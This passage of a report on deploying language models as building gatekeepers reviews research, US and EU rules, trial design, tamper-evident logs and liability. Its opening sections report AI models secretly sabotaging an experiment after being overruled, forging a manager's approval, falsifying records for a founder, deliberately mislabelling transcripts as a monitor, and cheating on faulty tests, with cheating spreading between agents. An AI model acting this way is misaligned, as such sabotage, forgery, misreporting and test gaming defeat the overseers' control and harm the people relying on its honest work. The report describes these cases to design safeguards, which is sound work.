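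Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models for such behaviour. In one scenario, a model works on an experiment at an AI company after its managers have overruled its objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 secretly sabotaged it once. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined, although all ten sometimes interfered openly. Each model had only 20 runs, so a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of secret sabotage of up to about 14 per cent.

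In another of their cases, closer to a guard's work, Gemini was helping to run a company's cybersecurity and learned that a coming review might limit its freedom to act. It introduced security procedures without permission and forged a manager's approval. Lynch and colleagues don't report how often this happened. At a gate, a forged approval could get an unlisted visitor past a policy engine, unless the engine accepts approvals only from the supervisor's own login.

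A model can also do harm by obeying a dishonest employee. In a third scenario, a company founder asks for help hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A guard who had let in the wrong person might similarly ask the gatekeeper model to alter the log.

These rates are a poor guide to what would happen at a gate. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would go wrong, and models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. A gatekeeper also has fewer tools than these agents and less reason to object to its work, but it could still object. If told to keep a distressed person outside on a freezing night, a model might open the door on moral grounds when it should have called a guard. At most sites, a lying visitor is probably more likely to cause a wrongful entry than a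 disloyal model is. Still, a site that gives the model control of a lock or a log should assume that the model could misuse it and then report that all is well.

Using a second model to check the first is not enough. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that an accurate label would train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the consequence was reversed, it did so 16.7 per cent of the time. Defining the labels more strictly cut the errors sharply. The transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, so a model reviewing visitor logs would rarely face such a conflict. A person should still check a sample of its reviews.

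### Cheating that spreads between agents

Operators of a site with many gates may want its gatekeepers to learn from a shared record of past decisions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In 17 experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems that each had a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agents were instructed to report such problems and not to cheat.

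Among agents who could see only honest work by their teammates, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent when the shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheat helped, but not enough to stop others from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than afterwards.

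Agents also cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A gatekeeper told that the door opens once a form is complete might similarly fill in the missing approval itself.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also had no honest way to pass, whereas a gatekeeper can always call a guard. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would copy each other's mistakes.

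A site can easily take precautions, though, by hiding each gate's decisions from the other gatekeepers and starting every conversation afresh. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. A fresh start therefore removed most of the effect of seeing the cheat, but did not prevent the cheating that occurred without it.

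### What US rules require

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets extra requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must presume that AI used for "control of access to, or the security of, government facilities" is high-impact, and this includes a language model that controls entry to a federal building.

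The presumption applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. A gatekeeper that opens the door by itself qualifies. One that only advises a guard may qualify too, because a system can be high-impact even with human oversight. The list includes translation when the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. An agency that thinks its system falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

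For high-impact AI, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real use
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not help develop it
- have a named person sign to accept the risk
- monitor the system for problems and for changes after deployment
- train its operators regularly
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a safeguard that limits serious harm
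- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, and they must stop using a system that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

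M-25-21's exemptions cover many of the most sensitive sites. The memo does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, such as those used for intelligence work, military command and classified information. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact requirements. The memo's definition of an agency excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, such as Y-12, but the memo covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf, so it is unclear whether it applies to those facilities. A passport office would have to meet all the requirements, but CIA headquarters would only have to follow the separate rules on classified rooms.

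The NRC has so far preferred to adapt its existing rules for nuclear plants. It began assessing how they apply to AI in June 2023 and published its final report on the gaps in October 2024. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted a data scientist at the agency who described the current regulations as "fairly flexible enough to adapt". The work is unfinished, and in May 2026 the NRC was looking for a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI at reactors and identify gaps in its guidance, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). Meanwhile, a plant that wanted to use a language model at its gate would have to fit it into rules written for human guards.

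### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list doesn't include control of entry to buildings, but a gatekeeper could still qualify, for example by identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometrics. That category leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A gatekeeper would also qualify if it inferred emotions or intentions from a visitor's face or voice. One that guards a power station or waterworks might qualify too, if it counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure. A gatekeeper that only talks to office visitors and checks their names against a list is probably not high-risk.

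The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign overseers with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

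The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A gatekeeping system run by a private contractor at an army base would therefore be exempt, but the same product at a civilian power station might not be.

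### A staged trial

A site can first run the model in shadow operation, in which it assesses real visitors but is not connected to the lock, and the guard does not see its conclusions. At a gate with 20 unlisted visitors a day, three months would provide about 1,800 cases, enough to measure a wrongful refusal rate of 5 per cent to within about one percentage point. But if an intruder comes only once every 50 days, the site would see about two in that time and learn almost nothing about false acceptances.

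Another weakness of shadow operation is that it does not test how the model handles a conversation if the guard does the talking. The model therefore has to interview at least some visitors itself, and the guard has to repeat every check afterwards.

The site needs covert testers to find out how the model handles impostors. They should arrive like ordinary visitors, without telling the guards, and return with better stories after each refusal. Some should try planted paperwork, and others should try to manipulate the guard. The site should withhold the detailed results from the supplier until the trial ends, so that the supplier can't train the model on the test. It should then tell the supplier about any weaknesses it found and test the repaired version with new attacks.

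If the results are good enough, the site can give the model one new power at a time, starting where mistakes are easy to reverse. M-25-21 exempts small, short federal pilots from its minimum practices if the chief AI officer has approved them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. A visitor who prefers a human guard should be able to have one. Each stage needs an end date, so that a trial does not become permanent without a review.

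### Logs that nobody can quietly change

After a wrongful entry, investigators need to know what the visitor said, which records the model consulted, which version was running, what command it sent and what the guard saw. Neither the model nor the supplier should be able to edit that history.

One way to protect a log is to chain its entries together. Software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

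*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which gives a completely different result if one character changes. Anyone who alters an old entry would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. If the site regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a separate organisation, the recalculated chain will not match the fingerprints held there.

The chain reveals later changes to an entry, but it does not reveal that an entry was false from the start, such as a report of an alarm that the model never raised. The door sensor, alarm system and telephone exchange should therefore write their own entries, which investigators can compare with the model's.

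### When to withdraw the model

The site should decide before the trial what would end it, because managers who have already spent the money will find reasons to continue. Some events should suspend the model's powers at once:

- it admits a tester to an area where the site has set a limit of zero
- it reports an alarm or a check that never happened
- it sends a command outside its permissions
- the supplier changes the model without notice or discovers a break-in.

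Other problems, such as a rise in wrongful refusals or in the time guards take to respond, call for a review.

If several sites share the model, a serious failure at one of them should suspend it at all of them until someone finds the cause. The sites would then need enough guards to take over every gate. A site that has dismissed its guards to save money may have no practical way to withdraw the model. The original budget should therefore include the cost of keeping enough guards in reserve.

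### Who answers for a wrongful entry

A model cannot pay damages, lose a clearance or go to prison, so responsibility has to rest with people and organisations. The site's operator is the obvious first choice, because it decided to use the model and controls the door. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view after a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer wrong information about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

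Inside the organisation, the person who signed to accept the risk should answer for the decision to deploy the model. A guard should answer for an approval only if he had the original records, enough time and the power to refuse. Otherwise the site would be paying him mainly to take the blame for the model's mistakes, which experiments show people easily miss.

The supplier should be liable for what it controls, such as unannounced updates, poor protection of its remote access, and false statements about test results. The contract has to say so, because suppliers usually try to limit their liability, and a refund of the licence fee would cover little of the loss if classified papers were stolen. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They could help an employee injured by an intruder, but they do not compensate a government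 for stolen secrets.

If the contractor who came to repair the cooling unit turns out to be an impostor, investigators should be able to name who approved the model for that door, who last changed it and who could have stopped her. The site isn't ready to start the trial until its managers can answer those questions.
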